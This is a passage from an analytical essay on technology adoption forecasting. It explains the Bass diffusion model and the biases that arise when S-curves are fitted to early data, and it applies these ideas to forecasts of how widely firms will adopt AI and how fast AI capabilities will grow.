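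*Calculate Potential Market Share Size for a New Product or Service* (Pemberton, 2019), an article for the research firm Gartner, describes product managers who win over executives by quoting the total market a product could ever address. It warns that this figure can easily overstate the realistic opportunity. Firms that sell AI have the same reason to prefer high numbers, and a research firm may find it easier to sell a report that predicts a boom.

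Some incentives favour caution instead. In *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, published in strategy+business, the editor Daniel Gross argues that people are often penalised more for being too optimistic than for being too cautious. That seems plausible for a public agency whose forecasts governments use for planning, but less so for a company raising money.

How to correct optimism depends on whether it is honest or deliberate. A forecaster who is honestly too optimistic may change a forecast after seeing how earlier technologies spread, but one who gains from a high number will look for reasons why the new technology is different.

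### Which technologies get forecasts

Published forecasts can overshoot on average even if no analyst is biased. Suppose ten technologies will each end up with a market of $1 billion, and an analyst's estimates are too high for five and too low for the other five, by the same amounts. If the analyst publishes reports only on the five that look largest, every published forecast overshoots.

Analysts also write most about technologies that already attract attention, and they can underestimate others by not forecasting them at all. Funk counted eight technologies that *Technology Review* never picked but that had sales above $10 billion by 2015. The largest was smartphones, at $400 billion, and the others included cloud computing and tablet computers. He found them by searching the business press for successes, so his list doesn't show how often the editors missed one.

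A few studies have counted both wrong predictions and missed developments. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) revisited predictions that a panel of medical experts made in 2001 about treatments for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. In 2017 a new panel judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or right in direction, but the first panel had missed three breakthroughs.

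### What audits of older forecasts found

In the best-known audit, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. He published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The experts used a five-point scale, with the top two ratings for predictions that had come true and the middle one for predictions that still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two categories.

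Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts were right. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

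Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the predictions. Muehlhauser takes this as their confidence that the innovations would happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are usually right 70% to 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener's wording is ambiguous, and they denied trying to predict the future. But they would apparently have bet at odds of five to one (a probability of 83%) on some of the 25 innovations they listed separately as "less likely", so they must have thought those on the main list more likely than that.

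Harsh judging doesn't seem to explain the low score. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, rated the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. Futurists who rate their own forecasts report higher scores. Hines and his colleagues put theirs at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%.

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, came to a harsher conclusion in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, which examined dozens of studies by companies, futurists and the business press that predicted growth markets. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, gives his estimate that only about 20% of such forecasts prove accurate. In 1972, for example, moving walkways were forecast to be a $6 billion business for Goodyear in the 1980s. Schnaars thought that forecasters fell in love with the technology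 and did not ask who would buy it, what it would cost and whether customers would have to change their habits. His material included *The Year 2000*, so his result is not fully independent of Albright's.

Short-range forecasts for established industries are far more reliable. In *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* (1988), Schnaars and Iris Mohr found that 80% of the magazine's annual industry outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction over the coming year.

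In *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) also tested the popular story that nobody foresaw the success of computers. They read what people had published about computers' prospects from the mid-1940s to 1964. Before 1950, experts failed to see how much computers would change. After that, expectations soared, and they looked sensible later only because sales soared too. Forecasters may have been just as enthusiastic about moving walkways as about computers, and luckier with computers.

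Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command systems scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. This is a reason not to judge AI forecasts by those about hibernation and moving walkways. But many of the successful forecasts were about whether a technology would exist. Only a few, such as the one about business computing, were about how widely people would use it.

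Most of these audits can detect overshoot much more easily than undershoot. If a forecaster says that a technology will exist by 2020 and it arrives in 2005, the forecast counts as correct, although it was 15 years too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones and found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. According to Kott and Perconti, the study counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the time horizon on either side, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Under 40% of forecasts for the next ten years met that standard, and 14% of longer ones.

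This comparison is the best evidence against a general bias towards optimism, but it may leave out some of the worst overshoots, because an event that never happens has no date to compare. It also covers many kinds of technological events, few of which involved the sort of adoption rate that AI forecasters publish.

### Solar power and mobile phones

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is the standard example of a forecaster that repeatedly forecast too little growth. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted its successive solar power forecasts against actual growth. According to strategy+business, the forecasts looked like steady lines and had lagged well behind the industry for 15 years. The IEA calls its projections scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, but planners and journalists have often used them as forecasts.

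The usual example from telecommunications is less well documented. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000, when the United States alone had more than 100 million. Most accounts are second-hand, and they differ on whether the forecast covered the United States or the world, but in either case it was too low by a factor of more than 100.

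Falling cost is one thing these technologies have in common. Solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, which brought in more buyers and paid for larger factories. Phones improved with each generation of computer chips. Albright suggested that the forecasts about computers were so good because the same kind of steady trend was already visible in 1967. Funk likewise found that cheaper electronics and faster internet connections lay behind both the magazine's few successes and the large markets it missed.

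Buyers of mobile phones also depended little on other people. They could call any landline from the first day, whereas a picture telephone was useless until friends had one too. Moving walkways, like robotaxis, depended on others acting first, since a city or an airport had to rebuild its pavements.

Solar power fits this explanation less well, because it depended on subsidies, grid connections and new kinds of loan. But the companies, banks and governments that had to act mostly had reasons to, and each step made the next one cheaper. Whether others gain by changing may be a better test than how many of them must change.

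Such patterns are easy to find after the fact, and people remember solar power and mobile phones because they succeeded. Albright's comparison is stronger evidence because he grouped the forecasts by field, not by outcome. But cheap electronics did not make every forecast come true. In 1989 Schnaars listed picture telephones among the failed forecasts, and video calls became common only decades later, once people owned phones and computers with cameras.

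A forecast depends as much on the method of projection as on the technology. If annual sales go 1, 2, 4, 8, a forecaster who extends the latest rise in a straight line expects 20 three years later, while one who assumes constant growth expects 64. If sales are still far from their ceiling, the straight-line forecast will be much too low, as it was for solar power. If the ceiling is 30, the straight-line forecast will be roughly right and the constant-growth forecast will be more than twice the true figure.

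## How the Bass model works

On an S-curve, the number of new adopters rises for some years and then falls. Straight lines and constant growth rates miss the fall because they assume that adoption will keep growing as it does today. Frank Bass, a marketing professor, gave an equation for this rise and fall in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on past sales of eleven durable goods, counting only each consumer's first purchase of a product.

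### From one assumption to an S-curve

The model covers only the people or firms that will adopt sooner or later. Their number, m, is the ceiling. F(t) is the share of them that have adopted by time t, so it starts at 0 and approaches 1. Bass made one assumption about those who have not adopted yet. For each of them, the chance of adopting now is

p + qF(t)

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of the chance of adopting that stays the same however many others have adopted. It represents outside influence, such as advertising and news coverage. The coefficient of imitation, q, represents the influence of earlier adopters, through word of mouth or the wish to keep up. Because the model multiplies q by F(t), this influence is zero at launch and grows with every new adopter.

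Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, both per year. At launch, a potential adopter has a 3% chance per year of adopting. Once half of the eventual adopters have the product, the chance is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% per year.

*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) turns the same idea into a rule for one simulated person. Each year the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person adopts if the first is below p, or if the second is below q times the share of their neighbours who have already adopted.

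To get the speed of diffusion, multiply the chance of adopting by the share of eventual adopters who have yet to adopt, 1 − F:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is the rate at which F is growing. As more people adopt, the first bracket gets bigger and the second gets smaller. At first the growing influence of adopters matters more, so diffusion speeds up. Later there are too few people left to influence, and diffusion slows down.

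Dividing both sides by the two brackets and integrating gives

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p × e^((p+q)t)

where e is about 2.718. Solving this for F gives the S-curve itself:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

The number of adopters at any time is m times F(t). Diffusion is fastest when F equals ½ − p/(2q), which is always a little under half of the ceiling. At that point the left side of the integrated equation equals q, so the time of the peak is

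t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is no larger than p, there is no later peak, and adoption is fastest on the day of the launch.

*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides adopters into innovators and imitators, as is usual. The equation gives everyone who has not yet adopted the same chance of adopting at any given time, so p is not the share of people who are innovators, although the labels can suggest it is. The values of p and q determine how many adoptions come from outside influence and how many from imitation. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, outside influence leads to about a fifth of all adoptions over the life of the product.

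### A worked example

The table shows the Bass curve for a hypothetical product with those values of p and q, alongside two forecasts based only on the first two years. One forecast extends the growth rate between years one and two, and the other adds the same number of new adopters each year. All figures are percentages of the ceiling.

| Years after launch | Bass model | Constant growth rate | Straight line |
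|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 20.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 48.1 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 114 | 23.3 |

In the Bass model, cumulative adoption grows 2.38 times between the first year and the second. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass the ceiling, the total number of eventual adopters, before the end of year five, when the Bass curve has reached only a third of it. Adoption is fastest at about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted and another 11% are adopting each year. A straight-line forecast is too low because it ignores the years in which diffusion speeds up.

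An analyst would notice that 114% of the ceiling is impossible, but forecasts usually give adoption as a share of all firms. If the ceiling is 40% of firms, adoption is 1.4% of firms after one year and 3.4% after two, and the constant growth rate gives 46% by year five. That figure does not look absurd, but it is above the ceiling, and the Bass model gives 13%.

Ignoring the ceiling causes only a small part of this overshoot. If the analyst keeps p and q but drops the factor (1 − F), adoption reaches about 45% of the ceiling in year five, compared with 114%. Most of the error comes from projecting the second year's growth rate forward, which is so high because adoption began from zero. In the Bass model the growth rate falls every year. Total adoption grows 1.77 times in year three and 1.55 times in year four, even though more people adopt in each of those years than in the year before. Any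 forecast that projects a newly launched product at its early growth rate is likely to overshoot for the same reason.

The comparison favours the Bass model, because the figures treated as true come from the model itself. A real forecaster has to estimate p, q and m, which is hard with only a few years of sales data.

Different versions of the equation can give different forecasts from the same three parameters. Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, first writes it in yearly steps, where each year's new adopters depend on the total at the end of the previous year. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, this version gives 27% adoption after five years, compared with 33% for the continuous version, because people who adopt in January influence nobody until the next year. Values of p and q estimated with one version are therefore wrong for the other.

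The basic model also assumes that nobody stops using the product, but in BTOS a firm that stops using AI lowers the adoption rate. Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Guarnera and Sebastiani in which a fixed share of users quit each year and may adopt again later. If a tenth of users quit each year in the example, use would level off at about 76% of m.

### Typical values of p and q

The averages in the example come from Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's 1990 review of published estimates, which Albers cites. Later averages can be very different. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, a 2007 review by Chandrasekaran and Tellis found average values from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. For developed countries, the averages were 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q.

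With the developed-country averages, only 2.3% of eventual adopters have the product after five years, compared with 33% in the example. New adoptions peak after about 12 years instead of 6. Most of the difference comes from p, because imitation has little effect until there are some adopters to imitate. A forecaster who picks "typical" values can therefore predict fast or very slow diffusion and cite a published average for either.

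Albers also objects to averaging p and q separately across products, because the two estimates for any one product depend on each other and the averages can form a pair that describes no real product. He suggests comparing products by the year in which sales peaked and the share of cumulative sales made that year, then calculating p and q from those.

### The colour television forecast

Bass's 1969 paper included a long-range forecast of colour television sales, which became the model's best-known success. According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile first published by his own university, he had worked out the forecast in 1966. Sales were booming, and manufacturers had built enough capacity for 14 million sets a year. Bass predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at about seven million or a little less. He recalled getting angry phone calls and letters, some from Wall Street.

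The industry's optimism was consistent with a constant growth rate. In the summer of 1967, TIME reported that sales of color sets had risen from 2.7 million in 1965 to 4.7 million in 1966, an increase of 74%. Two more years at that rate would have brought sales to 14.2 million in 1968, almost exactly the capacity that manufacturers had built. Published forecasts were more modest. *The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966) projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, and manufacturers hoped for more than 7 million.

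By the time of the TIME report, sales were only 8% ahead of the previous year. Manufacturers had cut their 1967 estimate by a million, and 1.3 million sets were unsold. Sales peaked in 1968, as Bass had predicted, and some manufacturers went out of business. INFORMS gives no sales figure for 1968, so its account supports his timing better than his estimate of peak sales.

The model fits the years after the peak much less well. The Bass curve for yearly sales is symmetric, so sales three years after the peak should match sales three years before it. That implies about 2.7 million first-time buyers in 1971. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, Americans bought 6.2 million colour sets in 1971 and 8.4 million in 1973, well above the peak Bass had forecast.

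Some of those buyers already owned a colour set. The Commission notes that people who bought a new television usually kept the old one as a second or third set, and the Bass model excludes such repeat purchases. But many buyers must have been getting their first colour set. Around the start of 1967, TIME reported that 16% of American homes with a television had a colour set, and the broadcaster NBC expected 28% by the end of that year. If NBC's forecast was about right, well over half of homes still had no colour set when sales peaked in 1968.

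Bass therefore predicted the downturn that the industry missed, and his model corrected an overshoot over two years. Over five years it probably forecast too low, and a manufacturer that used his curve to plan for the 1970s would have built far too little.

A Bass curve fitted to the whole history of colour television sales explained only 23% of the variation in yearly sales. Albers compared fitted curves with the yearly sales of 36 products, including colour television, all of which had a roughly S-shaped path. The curves explained 91% of the variation for mammography and 89% for hybrid corn, but only 6% for home computers, and the median was about 42%. Some of the poor fits may come from the estimation method, which predicted sales from the number of earlier adopters instead of from the date.

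These results are less impressive than the smooth S-curves in most accounts of the model, because those curves usually show cumulative adoption. A running total of first purchases can only rise and must eventually flatten, so many different equations fit it closely. A company deciding how many sets to make next year needs the yearly figure.

Bass's method has also done well before a launch. *DIRECTV* describes a 1992 forecast of satellite television subscriptions, made two years before the period it covered. The forecasters based the model's values partly on surveys of buying intentions and partly on similar products. They compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good", though they were assessing their own work.

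### Logistic and Gompertz curves

The logistic curve, another S-curve common in adoption forecasts, is the Bass model with p set to zero, so only imitation drives it. It can't start from zero adopters, because there would be nobody to imitate, so a forecaster has to assume a few at the outset. Growth is fastest when adoption reaches half of its ceiling.

Benjamin Gompertz devised the Gompertz curve in the 1820s to describe death rates. Its equation is dF/dt = bF × ln(1/F), where F is the share of the ceiling reached and b sets the speed. Growth is fastest at about 37% of the ceiling, then slows over a long approach to the top. The curve suits products that some buyers adopt quickly and the rest adopt much more slowly.

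The choice of curve can change a forecast considerably. Suppose yearly growth in AI use peaks when 10% of firms in an industry have adopted it. The logistic curve then implies a ceiling of 20% of firms, and the Gompertz curve implies 27%. A Bass curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 gives about 22%. All three can match the early data about equally well.

### What q measures

An S-curve can appear even if nobody pays attention to what others buy, so a high coefficient of imitation, q, does not prove that people copy one another.

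Suppose households differ in the most they would pay for a gadget. These amounts follow a bell curve with an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $150. The gadget costs $800 in its first year, and the price falls by $100 a year. Each household buys as soon as the price drops to the most it would pay. About 2% of households have the gadget in the first year, 9% in the second, 25% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. A Bass model fitted to these figures would give a large q, even though no household imitated another. Differences in need could have the same effect if the product improved each year and became useful to more people.

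Price seems to have mattered a lot for colour television. TIME called high prices "undoubtedly the biggest reason" for the 1967 slump. Philco-Ford, which sold a set for $299, increased its sales by 65% in the first half of that year, while industry sales grew by 8%. Ward had also expected sales to rise further once manufacturers introduced smaller and cheaper sets. If falling prices brought in new buyers, that could help explain why sales in 1973 were higher than the peak Bass had forecast.

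In 1994, Bass, Krishnan and Jain added price and advertising to the model. In their version, the chance of adopting is (p + qF) multiplied by a factor that rises when the price falls or advertising increases. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, this factor stays constant. If the factor is 1.2, for example, the curve is identical to an ordinary Bass curve with p and q each 20% higher. A forecaster who fits the ordinary model will therefore get a good fit but mistake part of the price effect for imitation.

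In *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004) tested the two explanations on published Bass estimates from many countries. The ratio of q to p was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as expected if buyers wait until they can afford a product. But it was also higher for products with competing technical standards, whose buyers have good reason to see what others choose. Both explanations therefore have some support, and a high q doesn't show which one applies to a particular product.

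The difference matters most when conditions change. If the gadget's price stopped falling at $600, adoption would stay at 25%, while a Bass forecast based on earlier years would show it still rising. If imitation had been driving sales, adoption would keep rising even at a fixed price. A firm may start using AI because a competitor does, or because its office software now includes it. Publicity about early adopters could speed up adoption among firms that copy their competitors, but would do little for firms waiting for a cheaper or more useful product.

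## What goes wrong when the model is fitted to early data

For a new product, the only direct evidence about p, q and the ceiling, m, is a few years of adoption figures, which contain very little information about m.

### Why many ceilings fit the same early data

The reason is easier to see when the Bass equation counts adopters instead of shares. Let N be the number of adopters so far, which is m times F. The equation becomes

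dN/dt = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The term pm sets the pace of adoption at launch, and (q − p)N speeds it up. Only (q/m)N² slows it down, and this term is close to zero while N is small compared with the ceiling m. A forecaster can therefore estimate pm and q − p from early data, but not m by itself. Doubling m, halving p and lowering q slightly hardly changes the early part of the curve.

The table compares two hypothetical products. One has a ceiling of 20% of firms, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The other has a ceiling of 40%, with p = 0.015 and q = 0.365.

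| Years after launch | Adoption with a 20% ceiling | Adoption with a 40% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 25.3% |

The curves differ by a tenth of a percentage point after three years, too little for a typical survey to detect, but by nine points after ten years.

*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport, concludes that forecasters need data from after the point of fastest growth to work out how quickly a technology will spread. But *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that by the time forecasters can fit an S-curve with any certainty, most of the development has already happened and the forecast is of little use.

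### How large the errors are

Bass estimated his three values by regressing each year's sales on the number of earlier adopters and the square of that number. Many researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares, which searches for the p, q and m whose curve lies closest to the data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, tested this method on twelve past innovations by estimating the model from early data and re-estimating it as they added later years. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, even though the model treats the ceiling as fixed. The estimate of p rose by about 15%, and the estimate of q fell by about 10%. In many published studies, the estimated ceiling was close to the latest number of adopters.

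Real products may not follow the Bass model exactly, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also generated artificial data from Bass curves with known parameters. The estimates drifted by about the same amount, even though the model was exactly right for these data. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and q 30% too high. The bias shrank as they used more years of data and as adoption came closer to the ceiling.

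The error can be much larger near the start of the curve. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated 10,000 logistic curves and fitted each one using only its early part. When adoption had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value. For example, if the true ceiling were 40% of firms and 2% had adopted, a typical fit would put the ceiling at about 16%. At the same 5% stage, the fits also put the point of fastest growth seven years ahead, when it was really ten. The bias lasted until adoption reached 30% to 40% of the ceiling.

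Wagenvoort got those results with a fitting method suited to the noise in his data. When he applied nonlinear least squares to the same data, the median estimate improved to about 70% of the true ceiling, but a quarter of the estimates were more than 20 times too high.

An S-curve fitted to early data often shows adoption about to level off, so it can undershoot where a constant-growth forecast would overshoot.

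The ceiling estimate can also start too high. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction of the drift depends on the shape of the adoption curve. The estimated ceiling fell as more data came in if adoption had a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows, and rose if it had a longer slow start. They also tried a more flexible model that includes the Bass model as a special case. On real data it was more accurate one period ahead, but its forecasts got worse faster than the Bass model's at two and three periods ahead. Van den Bulte and Lilien also found that adding parameters made the estimates drift more.

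### Borrowing p and q from earlier products

Early data can't determine all three values, so forecasters often take p and q from similar past products and use the new data only to estimate the ceiling. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, about a third of eventual adopters have the product after five years. If 10% of firms have adopted it by then, the estimated ceiling is about 30% of firms.

The estimated ceiling depends heavily on which products the forecaster chooses. With the averages for developed countries, p = 0.001 and q = 0.51, which imply much slower adoption, the same calculation gives a ceiling of more than 400% of firms.

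A more flexible version treats the borrowed values as a starting point. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) pooled 213 applications and related their p and q to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method. Their Bayesian scheme combines the pooled values with data on the new product, giving the new data more weight as they accumulate. According to Langrené and colleagues, Arts and colleagues showed in 2011 that Bayesian methods can be accurate for environmentally friendly technologies even when early data are scarce.

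Langrené and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Venkatesan and colleagues, which found that a better search for the best-fitting curve did even more to remove the bias when there were no data from after the peak. A better search helps when ordinary software returns a poor fit, but it can't identify the right curve when many fit almost equally well.

Some forecasters use past cases without estimating p and q. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, rescaled the histories of 25 declining technologies to a common size and length and averaged them. Forecasts from this average curve were about as accurate as those from the Bass and logistic models, the two best of the four equations he tested. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data points matched or beat them all. MacRae studied decline rather than growth, but his results suggest that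 much of a diffusion model's value may come from the typical shape of past cases.

### Correcting the bias by simulation

Wagenvoort's first remedy needs no past products. It relies on his finding that early data give roughly the right growth rate and noise level, even when the estimated ceiling is far too low. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data and keep the estimated growth rate and noise level.
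2. Generate artificial S-curves with that growth rate and noise level and a known ceiling. Cut them off at different stages and fit each one in the same way as the real data.
3. Find the stage at which the artificial fits best match the real one, judging by how far ahead they place the point of fastest growth.
4. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the average bias at that stage, then re-estimate the other values.

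Suppose the fit to real data gives a ceiling of 16% of firms, and fits to artificial data at the matching stage give, on average, only 40% of the true ceiling. The corrected ceiling is then 16 divided by 0.4, or 40% of firms.

Wagenvoort tested the correction on 1,000 simulated series that had reached 5% of their ceilings. The median estimate rose from 40% of the true ceiling to about 100%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 60% to 125% of the true ceiling, compared with 20% to 55% before. The correction removed the bias but made the estimates more spread out.

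These simulated series had exactly the kind of noise that the method assumes, and the results got worse when Wagenvoort doubled the noise. He nevertheless applied the method to electric cars, using only 15 years of data with about four times as much noise as in the successful test. It forecast that electric cars would make up about 70% of new car sales by 2030, up from roughly 20% in 2024. He presents the forecast as an illustration, and it is too early to check.

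### Asymmetric curves and 120 past technologies

Wagenvoort's second remedy, developed with his supervisors and another colleague, uses past technologies to supply the information that early data lack. They collected 1,362 series and narrowed them down to 120 technologies, each of which had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling. They then described growth with the equation

r = k(1 − F^β)

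Here r is the growth rate, k is the initial growth rate, F is the share of the ceiling reached and β controls the symmetry of the curve. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. A value of β = 2/3 worked best overall. With that value, adoption rises fastest at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%, so the approach to the ceiling takes longer than the rise. When all 120 technologies were rescaled to the same size and speed, this single curve explained 93% of the variation.

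That figure describes a fit made in hindsight, when the ceilings were known. To forecast, the researchers start with a prior, which is a range of plausible ceilings, growth rates and dates, each with a probability. The most likely ceiling in their prior is 36 times current adoption. They then draw many curves that are plausible given both the prior and the data so far. The median of these curves is the forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

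The researchers tested the method on each technology using only the data up to the point when it had reached 5% of its ceiling. Sixty-eight technologies had enough early data. The table converts the median errors into multiples, so 2.0 means a typical forecast was twice or half the true figure.

| Share of the ceiling actually reached | Asymmetric curve | Logistic curve | Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
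| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Wagenvoort says the errors are typically within a factor of two, but his figures for the middle of the curve imply a typical factor of about 2.7. If 20% of firms ended up adopting the technology, half of all forecasts would have been below about 7% or above about 54%.

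The method largely removed the tendency to undershoot. When adoption was at 5% of its ceiling, the median forecast was about 7% too low, compared with almost 50% for the Gompertz curve. Forecasts made at 50% of the ceiling were typically off by a factor of 1.4, but the median was about 35% too high, probably because the prior favours ceilings far above current adoption.

For forecasts made at 5% of the adoption ceiling, the stated probability of an event differed from its actual frequency by as much as about 30 percentage points. Widening the forecast ranges cut the largest gap to about 14 points.

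The Bass model did much worse in the same test, and its forecasts were strongly biased downwards. But the researchers fixed q at 14 times p and did not adjust the prior to suit the Bass model, so they draw no firm conclusion about it. All the results may make the method look more accurate than it is, because the 120 technologies were all successful and the researchers used their full histories to choose β.

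Anyone applying the prior to the share of firms using a product would need to change it first, because that share can't exceed 100%. If a tenth of firms already use the product, its ceiling can't be more than ten times current adoption, let alone 36 times.

### Products that change and users who leave

These remedies still assume that the ceiling on adoption is fixed, but it can rise when the number of potential users grows, the price falls or the product improves.

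The basic model ignores users who quit, but it can still fit the data well. With p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a tenth of users quitting each year, use levels off at about 76% of m. An ordinary Bass curve with that ceiling, p = 0.039 and q = 0.29 follows exactly the same path, so a forecaster who saw only the number of current users could not tell that anyone had quit. Borrowing q from refrigerators, which people rarely give up, would give the wrong speed for a software subscription. If the software improved and only a twentieth quit each year, use would level off at 88% of m.

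John Norton and Bass extended the model in 1987 to products that come in successive generations. For two generations, the equations that Langrené and colleagues give reduce to

old generation = b₁F₁(1 − F₂)

new generation = F₂(b₂ + b₁F₁)

F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves, each starting when its own generation launches. b₁ is the market for the old generation, and b₂ is the extra market the new one opens up. Each market is the number of eventual adopters multiplied by how often they buy. The new generation takes a growing share, F₂, of the old one's customers and also attracts new customers.

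Suppose b₁ is 30% of firms, b₂ is 10%, and the new generation arrives three years after the old one, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 for both. Use of the old generation peaks at about 13% of firms in year eight. A forecaster who looked only at the old generation would conclude that the market had peaked. But another 10% of firms would be using the new one by then, and total use would be on its way to 40%. The two equations add up to b₁F₁ + b₂F₂, so replacement does not change total use, and the new generation adds to it only by attracting customers whom the old one could not.

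AI models replace one another much faster than this. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists Anthropic's releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a new version in October and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A model replaced after four months has barely begun its own S-curve, so its user numbers are almost no help in estimating the ceiling for AI. Vendors also often switch customers of an existing chatbot to the new model, so F₂ can jump without any customer deciding to adopt it.

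Forecasters therefore need to count users of AI as a whole, as the BTOS does. Even then, a new AI model may raise the ceiling by doing work that earlier ones could not. The Norton-Bass model can describe such a rise afterwards, but nobody can estimate b from adoption data alone for an AI model that does not exist yet.

### Announcing the plateau too early

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) criticizes a common use of S-curves, or sigmoids. It accepts that every exponential trend must end, but argues that forecasters keep predicting the end too early. Its examples include United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, solar power forecasts that were too low for years, and an S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI capabilities in February 2026.

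METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks it can complete about half the time, judged by how long they take a human expert. METR had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and found that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the past data more closely than METR's exponential, partly because they had chosen it to minimise the same error measure they used to compare the two. They offered it as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

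New results soon cast doubt on it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the central figures are hard to reconcile with a curve that was already flattening. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described progress as rapid in November 2026.

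The essay recommends Lindy's Law for trends that nobody understands well. Under this rule of thumb, a process will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is T / (T + x). Dating rapid AI progress from 2019 makes T seven years, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would raise that chance to about a third.

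A defender of S-curves could reply that the essay lists famous failures but leaves out the plateaus that forecasters predicted correctly, such as the peak in colour television sales that Bass foresaw. The essay's criticism also applies mainly to ceilings estimated from short series, which are often too low, for the reasons Van den Bulte and Lilien found, and not to S-curves with high ceilings, which do not predict an early plateau.

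The two sides also agree more than the essay's title suggests. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints gives almost exponential growth until the last curve flattens. The essay describes a similar pattern in airspeed records, where each new type of engine took over when the previous one reached its limits. So the two sides disagree about whether another breakthrough will come, and fitting a curve to past data can't settle that.

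Unlike capability, adoption has a known upper limit. The length of task that a model can complete could keep growing for a long time, but the share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%. At the past year's growth rate, every American firm would be using AI in less than four years, so that rate has to fall. The essay accepts that understanding the process is better than relying on Lindy's Law, and its example of what a forecaster should know is the number of people who can still catch a disease. For AI adoption, the corresponding number is how many firms have a use for AI, which is much less certain than the 100% limit.

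## What fintech forecasts teach as a reference class

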